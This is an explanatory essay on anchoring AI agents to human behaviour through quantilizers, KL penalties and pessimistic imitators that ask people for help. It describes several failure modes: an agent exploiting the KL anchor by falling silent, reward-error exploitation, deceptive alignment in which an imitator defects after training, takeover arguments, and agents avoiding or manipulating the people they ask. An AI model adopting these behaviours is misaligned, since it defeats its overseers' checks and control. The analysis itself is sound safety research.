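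A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 also has a divergence of 10 nats, but if Mixtral fell silent once in two billion conversations, the quantilizer would fall silent at most about once in 90,000 conversations.

### Total budget and budget per token

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents for 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The teacher gave empty responses about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20, although the lower divergence per token might be expected to make it act more like Mixtral.

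This happens because the agent incurs most of the penalty for silence at the start. Mixtral gives the first few blank responses a low probability, but once the transcript is full of blanks, it predicts more of them. Further blanks then add almost no penalty, and a longer conversation has room for more of them after the switch. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 likewise incurs one penalty of Δ bits when it stops acting like a person, and none after that.

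A small per-token limit can therefore allow a large total divergence. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes a million tokens can diverge by 10,000 nats in total. By the theorem, that is enough for a utility-seeking policy that needs about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, of extra code. Cohen and colleagues advise engineers who train language models to think about total divergence instead. A whole-trajectory quantilizer automatically limits total divergence to at most log(1/q), however long the trajectory is.

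A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL penalty works mainly at the level of sentences, keeping a model from writing gibberish but doing little to constrain its long-term plans. The model may then write beautiful paragraphs that conclude in favor of cheating. The penalty for this could indeed be small, because deciding to cheat may take one unlikely sentence, and everything after it can be ordinary prose.

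Recent training practice can weaken the anchor further. *ARMOR* (2026) measured divergence from the best model so far instead of the original base model, because anchoring to the base model quickly made performance worse. It describes this setup as typical of long training runs. Each time the reference model changes, the allowed divergence is measured from the new one, so a limit on each stage doesn't limit the total divergence from the original model, let alone from human behavior.

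### Do real imitators behave like the ideal one?

The argument behind Theorem 1 has four parts. A Bayesian imitator has to give some probability to things the demonstrators would never do. An optimizer can amplify that probability. Policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. And the imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behavior in new situations.

The experiment supports all of these except the claim about maximal reward. Silence is simple and may well be the best strategy for that score, but being the best is not what makes it simple. An agent that seized control of its own reward would properly test that claim, but Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to produce one.

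It is also uncertain whether neural networks resemble Solomonoff induction at all. Ebtekar and Cohen cite several recent papers suggesting that networks also prefer simple explanations. But a network that falls back on common answers or becomes overconfident in unfamiliar situations may assign less probability to inhuman behavior than a Bayesian imitator would. It may also assign less probability to the right action.

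Cohen and colleagues argue that people building ever more careful systems should worry about a problem that arises for unlimited careful reasoning. This is a fair warning about future systems, but it gives no estimate of the share s in any current imitator.

### Objections and alternatives

A LessWrong commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that any plan to keep an AI close to human behavior works only until someone wants the AI to do what people can't. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this, since they claim a way to get decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, not the best performance possible.

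Another commenter replied that if designers can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate from normal behavior too. A third disagreed, because a person can recognize a win at chess or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. That seems right about capability, but it is less reassuring about safety because the hidden harms are in the steps.

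One commenter compared the silent teacher to the tiny changes that fool image classifiers, and proposed penalizing divergence at several scales, such as in a summary of the conversation as well as in its tokens. Summarizing never increases the KL divergence between two distributions, so a limit on the total divergence over the full text already limits the divergence between summaries. The extra penalty would help only if it used a separate model that had learned more reliably what human conversations look like in outline.

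Designers can also change the score so that it avoids overrating unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to do this. A KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but training with the pessimistic one went better without any penalty. The paper measured how often the trained model's responses won comparisons, which gives little evidence about rare disasters. For a quantilizer, such a score would help by moving strange trajectories out of the top fraction q, where s no longer matters.

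An optimizer can also exploit errors in the score while staying close to a perfect imitator. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the base policy produces an error of a million or more once in a trillion tries. Raising that rate to once in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score but adds under 0.00016 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the true value stays close to that of the base policy.

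Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random from everything scoring above a threshold, which is essentially a quantilizer. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than it does, the agent's average true value falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q then does no better than imitation, and its cost bound is looser. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, although one of the tests was ambiguous.

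Ebtekar and Cohen use the imitator's weakness as a safety measure. Their agent's actual rewards are between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is very large. After any simple new event, the agent can't rule out a model in which everything was normal until that event and the reward is −L from then on. If that model has a probability of 0.001 and L is 10,000, the expected reward is at most about −9. Control passes to a trusted mentor whenever the expected reward is −1 or lower.

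With a large enough L, the optimizing part of the agent is never the first to cause an event of a given simplicity. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles both the L required and the limit on how often the agent may have to hand over control. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent also has no way to distinguish good novelty from bad, so the method may prevent achievements beyond those of all its mentors as well as catastrophes.

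## Could a very capable imitator stop behaving like a person?

An optimizer can pick out inhuman behavior that an imitator gives a small probability. Some researchers suspect that a capable imitator could become dangerous even without an optimizer, because training might produce something inside it that pursues its own goal. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who worked on the theorem about exploiting an imitator's ignorance, think this is unlikely. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), they answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction.

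They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, so they say anyone who expects the opposite should explain each step very carefully.

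A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that nobody has data on what people would do if they suddenly had the power to dominate everyone else, and that some would surely use it. This is a fair objection to the first half of the argument, since the fact that nobody has succeeded doesn't show that nobody would try. The second half is stronger because, as another participant pointed out, someone who ruled the world would still want other people in it, though a tyranny would be a disaster even without extinction.

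The critic also thought imitation was probably safe, but because it was unlikely to give an AI such powers in the first place. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly sees no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it learned from, and treats this as a drawback. It proposes predicting what people would do under conditions that the designers specify, and those people might be more capable than any in the data. Such people have no accident record, so a quantilizer built on predictions of them would lose much of the benefit of human data. Even an ordinary imitator can exceed its demonstrators in some ways, since it can make fewer slips than they do and combine what different people know.

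### Do good predictions require goals?

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that an AI that only answered questions would still need goals to decide how to think, for example when choosing what information to acquire or how to improve its own code. He was responding to people who proposed such an AI and thought it wouldn't need goals.

Cohen and Hutter describe one way an imitator could stop behaving like a person, which they call the Attention Director Argument. Predicting a person well may require decisions about what to pay attention to. The part of the imitator that makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and it could best achieve this by taking control of humanity and using all available resources to improve its predictions.

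Suppose part of an imitator chooses which paragraphs of an email to reread before it predicts the reply. Two models of the effects of these choices fit its experience equally well. In the first, a choice affects only the calculation in progress. In the second, the calculation runs on a computer on Earth, and a choice might also affect the outside world, perhaps through a hardware fault. Cohen and Hutter argue that the first model is much simpler, so this part of the imitator would use it and have no reason to consider taking over anything.

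Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model needs extra complexity, even though an imitator must already know a lot about Earth to predict people, and Earth includes the computer. To choose between actions, an agent has to work out what would follow from each one, including those it never takes. Even a perfect description of Earth includes only the actions the agent does take, so the second model must also connect every possible choice to the state of one particular computer.

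This rebuttal assumes that the choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before it finishes. That assumption is safe for an imitator trained on fixed recordings, but less safe if the imitator acts in the world and engineers keep training it on the results. For example, an assistant's predictions of a manager's decisions might improve after it fills the manager's calendar with routine meetings. Its training data would then include effects on the outside world. Its goal would still have to cover later predictions as well as the current one, and Cohen and Hutter see no reason for training to produce such a goal.

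Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 Twitter post that if an AI can simulate a person doing means-end reasoning, then it contains the ability to do that reasoning somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter call their reconstruction of this the Rational Subroutine Argument. In their version, the subroutine that does the reasoning then finds that controlling humans would help achieve its ends.

They reply that producing a plan doesn't carry it out. A subroutine might work out which emails and payments would get some computers manufactured, but the computers won't be made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. To affect the world directly, the subroutine would have to plan by choosing what to write into the memory of the machine it runs on. Imitating human reasoning doesn't require this. They also call human reasoning "a bit lazy", unlike a search that would use every resource within reach.

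The rebuttal is convincing for an imitator trained on records of people. It is weaker if the training data also includes records of AI agents, because an agent that edits files on its own machine already makes plans using roughly the dangerous kind of action.

### Would it learn the person's limits?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger raised a different problem. People plan, so a good imitator of their decisions will probably learn an approximation of their planning process. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger later explained that he was worried about superhuman planning because it is presumably simpler to describe than human planning.

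Suppose it takes 10 bits of code to specify that a planner looks only a year ahead. Under Solomonoff induction, which halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit, a planner with no limit then starts with about 1,000 times the weight of the limited one. Now suppose the record contains a decision that the limited planner would always make but the unlimited planner would make only one time in 1,000. That decision cancels the advantage. A second such decision leaves the unlimited planner with about a thousandth of the limited planner's weight.

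Cohen and Hutter's rebuttal relies on there being many such decisions. No person has ever taken over the world just to be sure of finishing a task, so even very thorough human work, such as their example of agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from optimal planning. An imitator also has to account for its whole dataset, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated.

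But the limits have to show in the data. If every demonstration comes from a grocer ordering lettuce that spoils within a week, the two planners place the same orders and the unlimited one keeps its advantage. They would differ only when the grocer's imitator had to decide something with longer-term consequences, such as whether to drive a competitor out of business. A broad record of human behavior is much less likely than a narrow one to miss this difference.

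Krueger was cautious about the argument, allowing that small mistakes in imitating a person may be harmless and that designers could choose a kind of model that can't easily represent planning.

Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is the source of what Cohen and Hutter call the Character Destiny Argument. In this argument, an imitator of human text infers that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It predicts that the story continues with the AI taking over the world, and its predictions are its actions, so it acts accordingly. Branwen offered this scenario as plausible enough to discuss, not as likely. The story also draws on reinforcement learning research, so it isn't purely about imitators.

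Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would reach this conclusion by itself, since people did write its data. Someone could prompt it with the opening of such a story, as happened with ChaosGPT. Even then, it would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so the villain's schemes would fail even if the imitator had internet access.

This assumes that the imitator knows no more than one author does, and it covers only world takeover. Many novelists could write a convincing threat or a command that deletes a company's files, and an agent with access to email and a server could send the threat or run the command.

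### Imitating people only until training ends

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Applied to imitators, it goes as follows:

1. Training could produce a network that simulates how a person would act and outputs the result.
2. It could instead produce a network containing an agent with some other goal. This agent understands that it is in training, and that training will alter it if it predicts people badly.
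3. The agent therefore makes the network imitate people well, so that its goal survives.
4. After training, it stops imitating and pursues the goal.

Both networks fit the training data equally well, so the data are no evidence for the first over the second. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes the same possibility for predictors. Making good predictions may be a useful step toward many simple goals, so training might produce a model with one of those goals instead of the intended one. The model might then defect once it expects no further penalty for bad predictions.

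The possibility of a deceptive imitator is a serious challenge to Cohen and Hutter's main argument. Its behavior would be impossible to distinguish from a person's until it defected, and easy to distinguish after that. Training it against a discriminator would not help, because the discriminator compares only outputs, not how the imitator produces them.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, although Hubinger says the paper's position applies to any kind of machine learning. The paper also says only that deceptive alignment might happen, not that it is the more likely result.

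They have two further objections. First, the agent needs surprisingly specific beliefs. It has to believe that it will still exist after the next adjustment to the network, and that what it does now will affect a later period when it is free to act. Predicting people requires neither belief. An agent that considered nothing beyond the current prediction would predict just as well.

Second, the agent couldn't protect itself. Some other part of the network must be computing what a person would do, and during training the agent's only job is to approve the result. A fixed rule that always approved would work just as well, and training should eventually replace the agent with such a rule or put its parameters to better use. The agent can't prevent this, because its only alternative is to withhold approval, which makes the predictions worse and leads training to make the changes it is trying to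 avoid.

The agent might share its parameters with the part that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both the subjects of photographs and the artists in audio recordings. If engineers stop training it on audio, its ability to recognize artists fades as the shared parameters adapt to photographs. They expect that an unused ability to scheme will fade in the same way.

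They admit that the argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. It also requires training to continue long enough after the agent appears, and they don't estimate how long that is. An imitator would regularly use planning to predict ambitious or deceitful people, so any parts of that planning machinery that a hidden agent also uses might last.

### Christiano's Cartesian demon

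Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns predictors, like Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses include every explanation a computer program can express. Some of those programs describe other universes in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings might guess that someone relies on such a predictor, and produce data that matches what it has already received. Their universe then becomes one possible explanation of the data. At an important moment they change the data, and the predictor outputs whatever they have chosen, such as the design of an AI that serves their interests.

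Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences. They object that the beings have to guess which data to produce. Christiano suggests that the beings would pick at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit. But the hypothesis that the data came from a random world of that kind explains just as much and is simpler because it leaves out the beings. If the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too.

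Christiano and Cohen debated this online in 2021. Christiano argued that the output of one particular camera on Earth is very hard to specify, and that an advanced civilization could place its data in many locations that are easier to specify. Even if the civilization had only a 1 percent chance of trying this, that would add just 7 bits to the explanation. Cohen replied that the beings can't know which part of their universe a predictor would read, however intelligent they are. They did not reach agreement.

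In a later post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former skeptic no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is a computer inside the world it is predicting, so it has no built-in reason to expect a robot's observations rather than readings from the middle of a star. Beings who want influence, however, would concentrate on decision-makers.

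But Christiano's post lists many conditions that the other universe must meet. It has to be simple to describe, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and provide enormous computing power, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. Christiano guesses that none of this is a problem in practice, and notes that any machine people could build would only approximate Solomonoff induction. He also considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI that people will actually create, and other risks are more pressing for a quantilizer that pays invoices.

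### Looking for goals in trained models

This is hard to test on the best-known AI systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* notes that all the leading language models are reinforcement learning agents that started from a purely predictive model. If one of them pursues a goal nobody intended, reinforcement learning may be the cause, so a fair test has to use the predictive model alone.

Alarming output is ambiguous. A predictive model that writes about escaping from its servers may be accurately predicting a science fiction writer. It may also produce lies and threats because they are common in human text. To show that the model has a goal of its own, researchers would need to find departures from human behavior that consistently serve the same end.

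Suppose an imitator of accounts clerks sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, twice as often as clerks do. If the wrong payments go to hundreds of unrelated accounts, the imitator is probably inaccurate. If the extra ones all go to the same account, something is directing them there, though it could be a backdoor that an attacker planted in the demonstrations. A deceptive imitator would make no such payments while it expected anyone to check, so finding none would be little evidence against deceptive alignment.

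### Why a safe imitator may not make a safe quantilizer

Cohen and Hutter distinguish imitators from long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible. They consider such agents a real extinction risk and advise regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. A quantilizer falls between them, and becomes more like the planning agents as q shrinks.

The rebuttals are mostly arguments that a harmful explanation of human data is more complicated than a harmless one. But the harmful one can still have a small share of the imitator's probability, which a quantilizer can multiply by up to 1/q if the resulting plans score well.

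"Probably safe" can mean that every imitator has a small chance of departing from human behavior on each attempt, or that there is a small chance that training has produced an imitator that always departs once it is in use. The table gives the chance of a departure on one attempt, assuming that departures outscore everything else.

| What may be wrong with the imitator | Plain imitation | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
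|---|---|---|---|
| It departs on 1 attempt in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| There is a 1% chance that it departs on 1 attempt in 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| There is a 1% chance that it always departs | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first two cases, plain imitation is equally safe and selection causes most of the danger. In the last case, selection makes no difference, and the only remedy is a better imitator. A designer told that an imitator is 99 percent likely to be safe needs to know which case accounts for the other 1 percent.

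The departures described in the six arguments also differ in how likely they are to score well. An imitator that continues a story about a rogue AI will probably do badly on a proxy like invoices paid per hour, so a quantilizer would discard most of what it wrote. An unlimited planner like the one Krueger describes is more worrying. If the demonstrators were trying to achieve roughly what the proxy measures, the planner's plans would score higher than theirs, because it pursues the same goal without their limits. A deceptive agent that knew the proxy could also design its plans to be selected, just as a malicious demonstrator could.

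## Can asking people for help restore the guarantee?

An imitator that is unsure what a person would do could ask one before acting, instead of assigning a small probability to inhuman behavior that an optimizer could exploit. DAgger also relies on an expert, but it collects the expert's corrections after the imitator has acted.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked this out for an agent that acts continuously and cannot start over. Their pessimistic imitator is designed to underestimate how likely a person is to take each action.

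### The pessimistic imitator

A pessimistic imitator starts like a Bayesian one, with a list of models of the human, each weighted by how well it has predicted the person's actions. At each step, it then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and makes a shortlist. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
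2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it lets the human choose the action, and it learns from the choice.

Suppose a supplier emails new bank details to a company. A clerk can phone the supplier to confirm them, confirm by email, or pay without checking. The table shows three invented models of the clerk, all of which make the shortlist if α = 0.01.

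| | Phone | Email | Pay unchecked | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weight 0.90) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – |
| Model B (weight 0.08) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | – |
| Model C (weight 0.02) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| Bayesian imitator | 0.886 | 0.097 | 0.017 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Model C makes the Bayesian imitator more likely to pay unchecked. It can't do that to the pessimistic imitator, because adding a model to the shortlist can't raise any action's probability. Whichever of the three models is true, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerk does.

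The more the models disagree, the more often the imitator asks for help. In the earlier example of the first invoice over $1 million, one model gives phoning the supplier a probability of one and the other gives it zero. Each action's lowest probability across the two models is zero, so the imitator always asks, provided α is small enough to keep the second model. A single answer is then enough to show which model is right.

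### What the theorems promise

Suppose one of the models matches the human exactly and has a starting weight of w. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the chance that the model ever leaves the shortlist is at most 1 percent.

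They also limit how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and there are n possible actions, then:

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ n × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum is finite, questions must become rare, but they never have to stop. For example, θ could fall as 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps, which would give about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

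With three actions and the values above, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁹ requests for help. An imitator that made one decision per second and asked for help every time would take longer than the age of the universe to reach it.

The imitator asked for help far less in a simulation, where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency using a list of about half a million models. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times, or on about 4 percent of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation. The simulated clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none did in any of 20 runs. However, the list included the true model by design, so the simulation did not test the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

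The human's answers also affect what happens, so an action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as if the human made every decision. In the table, if model A is true, the total probability of confirming by email is 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.09 = 0.117, or 1.3 times the clerk's. These factors multiply over a task, so if the probabilities of asking add up to 3 along a trajectory, that trajectory is at most e³ (about 20) times as likely as if the human made every decision.

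Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any bad event without knowing in advance how often the imitator will ask for help. The bound is very weak, so it is mainly useful for things the human would never do. For 100 steps and the values above, it drops below 100 percent only if the event's probability with the human acting has nearly 39 million zeros after the decimal point. The bound also requires the world and the human to respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it.

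### Quantilizing a pessimistic base

Write H(a) for the human's probability of action a, P(a) for the pessimistic imitator's, and s for the sum of P over all actions, which is 0.7 in the table. A quantilizer can go down the ranked actions as usual, adding up P until it reaches q, and divide by q. As long as the true model is on the shortlist:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q ≤ H(a)/q.

This is the original cost bound, measured against people instead of the imitator, and it no longer includes the fidelity gap. If s is less than q, the actions receive only s/q of the probability, and the quantilizer asks the human with the remaining probability, 1 − s/q. The human's answers then add at most k, the human's average cost, to the limit of k/q.

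Designers who never want the agent to ask could instead divide P by s so that it adds up to 1. The bound then becomes weaker:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/(q × s) ≤ H(a)/(q × s).

The next table uses q = 0.1 and time saved as the proxy utility, so paying without checking scores highest and phoning scores lowest. If the clerk behaves like model A, the 1/q bound limits unchecked payments to 10 percent.

| Base distribution | Email | Pay unchecked | Ask |
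|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian imitator | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Pessimistic, not rescaled | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Pessimistic, rescaled | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Pessimistic, asking first | 60% | 10% | 30% |

In the last row, the agent asks with probability 1 − s and otherwise quantilizes the rescaled base. The two factors of s cancel, so the agent's own choices also satisfy the 1/q bound. This version seems better where people are available to answer. Without rescaling, the agent never asks here, because s is greater than q, so it never learns which model is right. Cohen and colleagues' limit on questions applies to plain imitation, so a quantilizer would need its own proof.

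The bound also holds for whole trajectories, because if the probability of each step is at most the human's, the product is too. But s shrinks as the trajectory gets longer. If the imitator leaves 1 percent of the probability unassigned at each step, s is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.0066 after 500. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer that isn't rescaled could then choose a complete 500-step plan only 6.6 percent of the time, and would have to ask for help the rest of the time. Rescaling would remove the need to ask, but it would raise the multiplier from 10 to about 1,500.

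*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves the matching result for KL penalties. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is within the same divergence of the human.

### A planner with a mentor

The pessimistic imitator was developed from an agent that plans for reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes this earlier agent, which has many models of how the world works. It considers the most plausible models, enough to cover a fraction β of its belief, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It may hand the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better, and always does so when every plan's worst-case expected reward is zero.

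In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. If β is close enough to 1, the agent is also unlikely ever to be the first to cause a given kind of event, even one its designers never thought of. This works because the agent can't rule out a model in which the event ends all reward forever. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent relies on similar caution about the unknown.

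The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true model of the world starts with a weight of 0.01, and the model with the disastrous ending has a millionth of that weight. To keep the chance of failure below 1 percent, the theorem requires 1 − β to be at most one in 10 billion. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for an agent with so many models, and no upper bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

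An agent that avoids new kinds of events also doesn't necessarily behave like a person. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. The agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This is harmless with coins, but it means the agent doesn't preserve human probabilities, so it doesn't provide a human base distribution.

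### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of weighted models with a measure of similarity between situations. The agent tries to get through T steps without a catastrophe, and at any step it can ask a mentor what to do.

Their first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that the agent learns nothing about the others from an answer in one. The agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked, and over enough steps the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

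The problem is solvable under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and an action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations as what the mentor would do there. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but before acting it checks for a close enough earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the action it now proposes. If there is none, it asks. As T grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

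*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. If n numbers describe each situation, both the number of questions and the shortfall in reward grow roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table shows the resulting number of questions, ignoring the constants in the bound.

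| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question after 1 million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

A camera image contains millions of numbers, so the guarantee provides almost no assurance about an agent that works from raw images. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. They expect that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce how often the agent asks for help, and a human-anchored quantilizer would already have such data.

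A more basic problem is that their mentor always takes the same action in the same situation, so a quantilizer would have only one action to choose from. Kosoy's 2019 result, which they discuss, is closer to what a quantilizer needs. It allows a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, and shows that the agent eventually does nearly as well as possible. But it assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

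### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

Nobody has built a pessimistic imitator of a real person. The theoretical version considers every program that could describe the human, which is far too many to run. Cohen and colleagues also concede that no computer model will match a real demonstrator exactly. They think the guarantee might still roughly hold if the best model the imitator considers assigns a low probability to bad events, but they haven't proved it.

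Engineers could approximate the shortlist with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same demonstrations. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and others in which handing control to the demonstrator when an ensemble disagreed made an imitator more robust. But the networks can agree and still be wrong. Suppose an email that appears to come from the company's chief executive gives new bank details, and the records contain no similar case. If five networks each assign a 1 percent probability to paying without checking, the lowest probability is 1 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that scores actions by time saved then pays every time, even if the real clerk never would.

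Adding more networks helps only if at least one avoids the mistake. Networks trained on the same records are likely to have the same gaps. Consensus among separately sourced models is meant to reduce this problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls ensembles a possible step forward but is reluctant to endorse them where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

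### Problems with the questions themselves

Even an agent that estimates its uncertainty perfectly needs someone to answer its questions in time. A trading agent that makes a thousand decisions a second and requests help with 0.1 percent of them asks one question every second. A car at 60 miles per hour travels about 880 feet in the ten seconds a distracted passenger might need to take over. Designers can have the agent wait or stop in the meantime, but the human demonstrations may not show how safe that is, because people rarely do things like stop in the middle of a highway to think.

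A person asked for help may not know what to do either. The agent asks mostly about unusual cases, so the accident rate measured on ordinary work may be far lower than the rate for people's answers. The 1/q bound still holds, but nobody knows the value of k that 1/q multiplies. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never have stumbled into alone. Asking people what they would do is therefore safer than asking them to approve a plan the agent has already made. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

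An optimizer may also have a reason to avoid asking for help. If designers give a score of zero to any task the agent interrupts with a question, they encourage it to act whenever it can. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans would then favor plans that stay in situations where its models agree. This can usefully keep the agent on familiar work, but it is harmful if the models agree on something false. If designers reward questions instead, the agent could earn points by asking about everything.

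The agent can also influence the answers. If it tends to ask late on Friday afternoons, it will get hurried answers and learn from them as if they were the person's normal judgment. A fixed rule for when to ask, outside the control of the part that optimizes for a high score, would help. But the agent's earlier actions would still affect which situations come up, so the rule wouldn't completely prevent this influence.

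### Handing over control in practice

Practical systems usually ask a person for help when an estimate of error crosses a threshold. Cohen and colleagues describe one by Zhang and Cho that learns to predict the imitator's errors. Hoque and others added a second, much lower threshold, and once the person takes over, they stay in control until the predicted error falls below it. The person answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

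*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes a robot that decides before each attempt at a task whether it or a human should be in control. The robot estimates its own chance of success and compares the human time needed to demonstrate the task with the time needed to rescue it after a failure. This method reduced total human effort on two simulated tasks and one real task.

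Suppose a demonstration takes one minute and rescuing the robot after a failure takes five. If the robot's chance of success is estimated at 70 percent with no uncertainty, the expected rescue time is 1.5 minutes, so the robot asks for a demonstration. If the estimate is uncertain, Rigter and colleagues' method adds a bonus to it. With a bonus of 15 percentage points, the robot acts as if its chance were 85 percent. The expected rescue time is then 0.75 minutes, so the robot tries the task itself.

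Greater uncertainty therefore makes this robot less likely to ask for help, whereas it makes the pessimistic imitator more likely to ask. This is sensible when a failure wastes only five minutes and helps in estimating how good the robot is, but not when a failure can't be undone. The method also assumed, for simplicity, that the human operator always succeeds.

The shirt-hanging robot that Hu, Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, because a person decides when to take over. But that person has to watch the robot and recognize when it is about to fail, which is much easier when a shirt is slipping than when a business plan has a hidden flaw.
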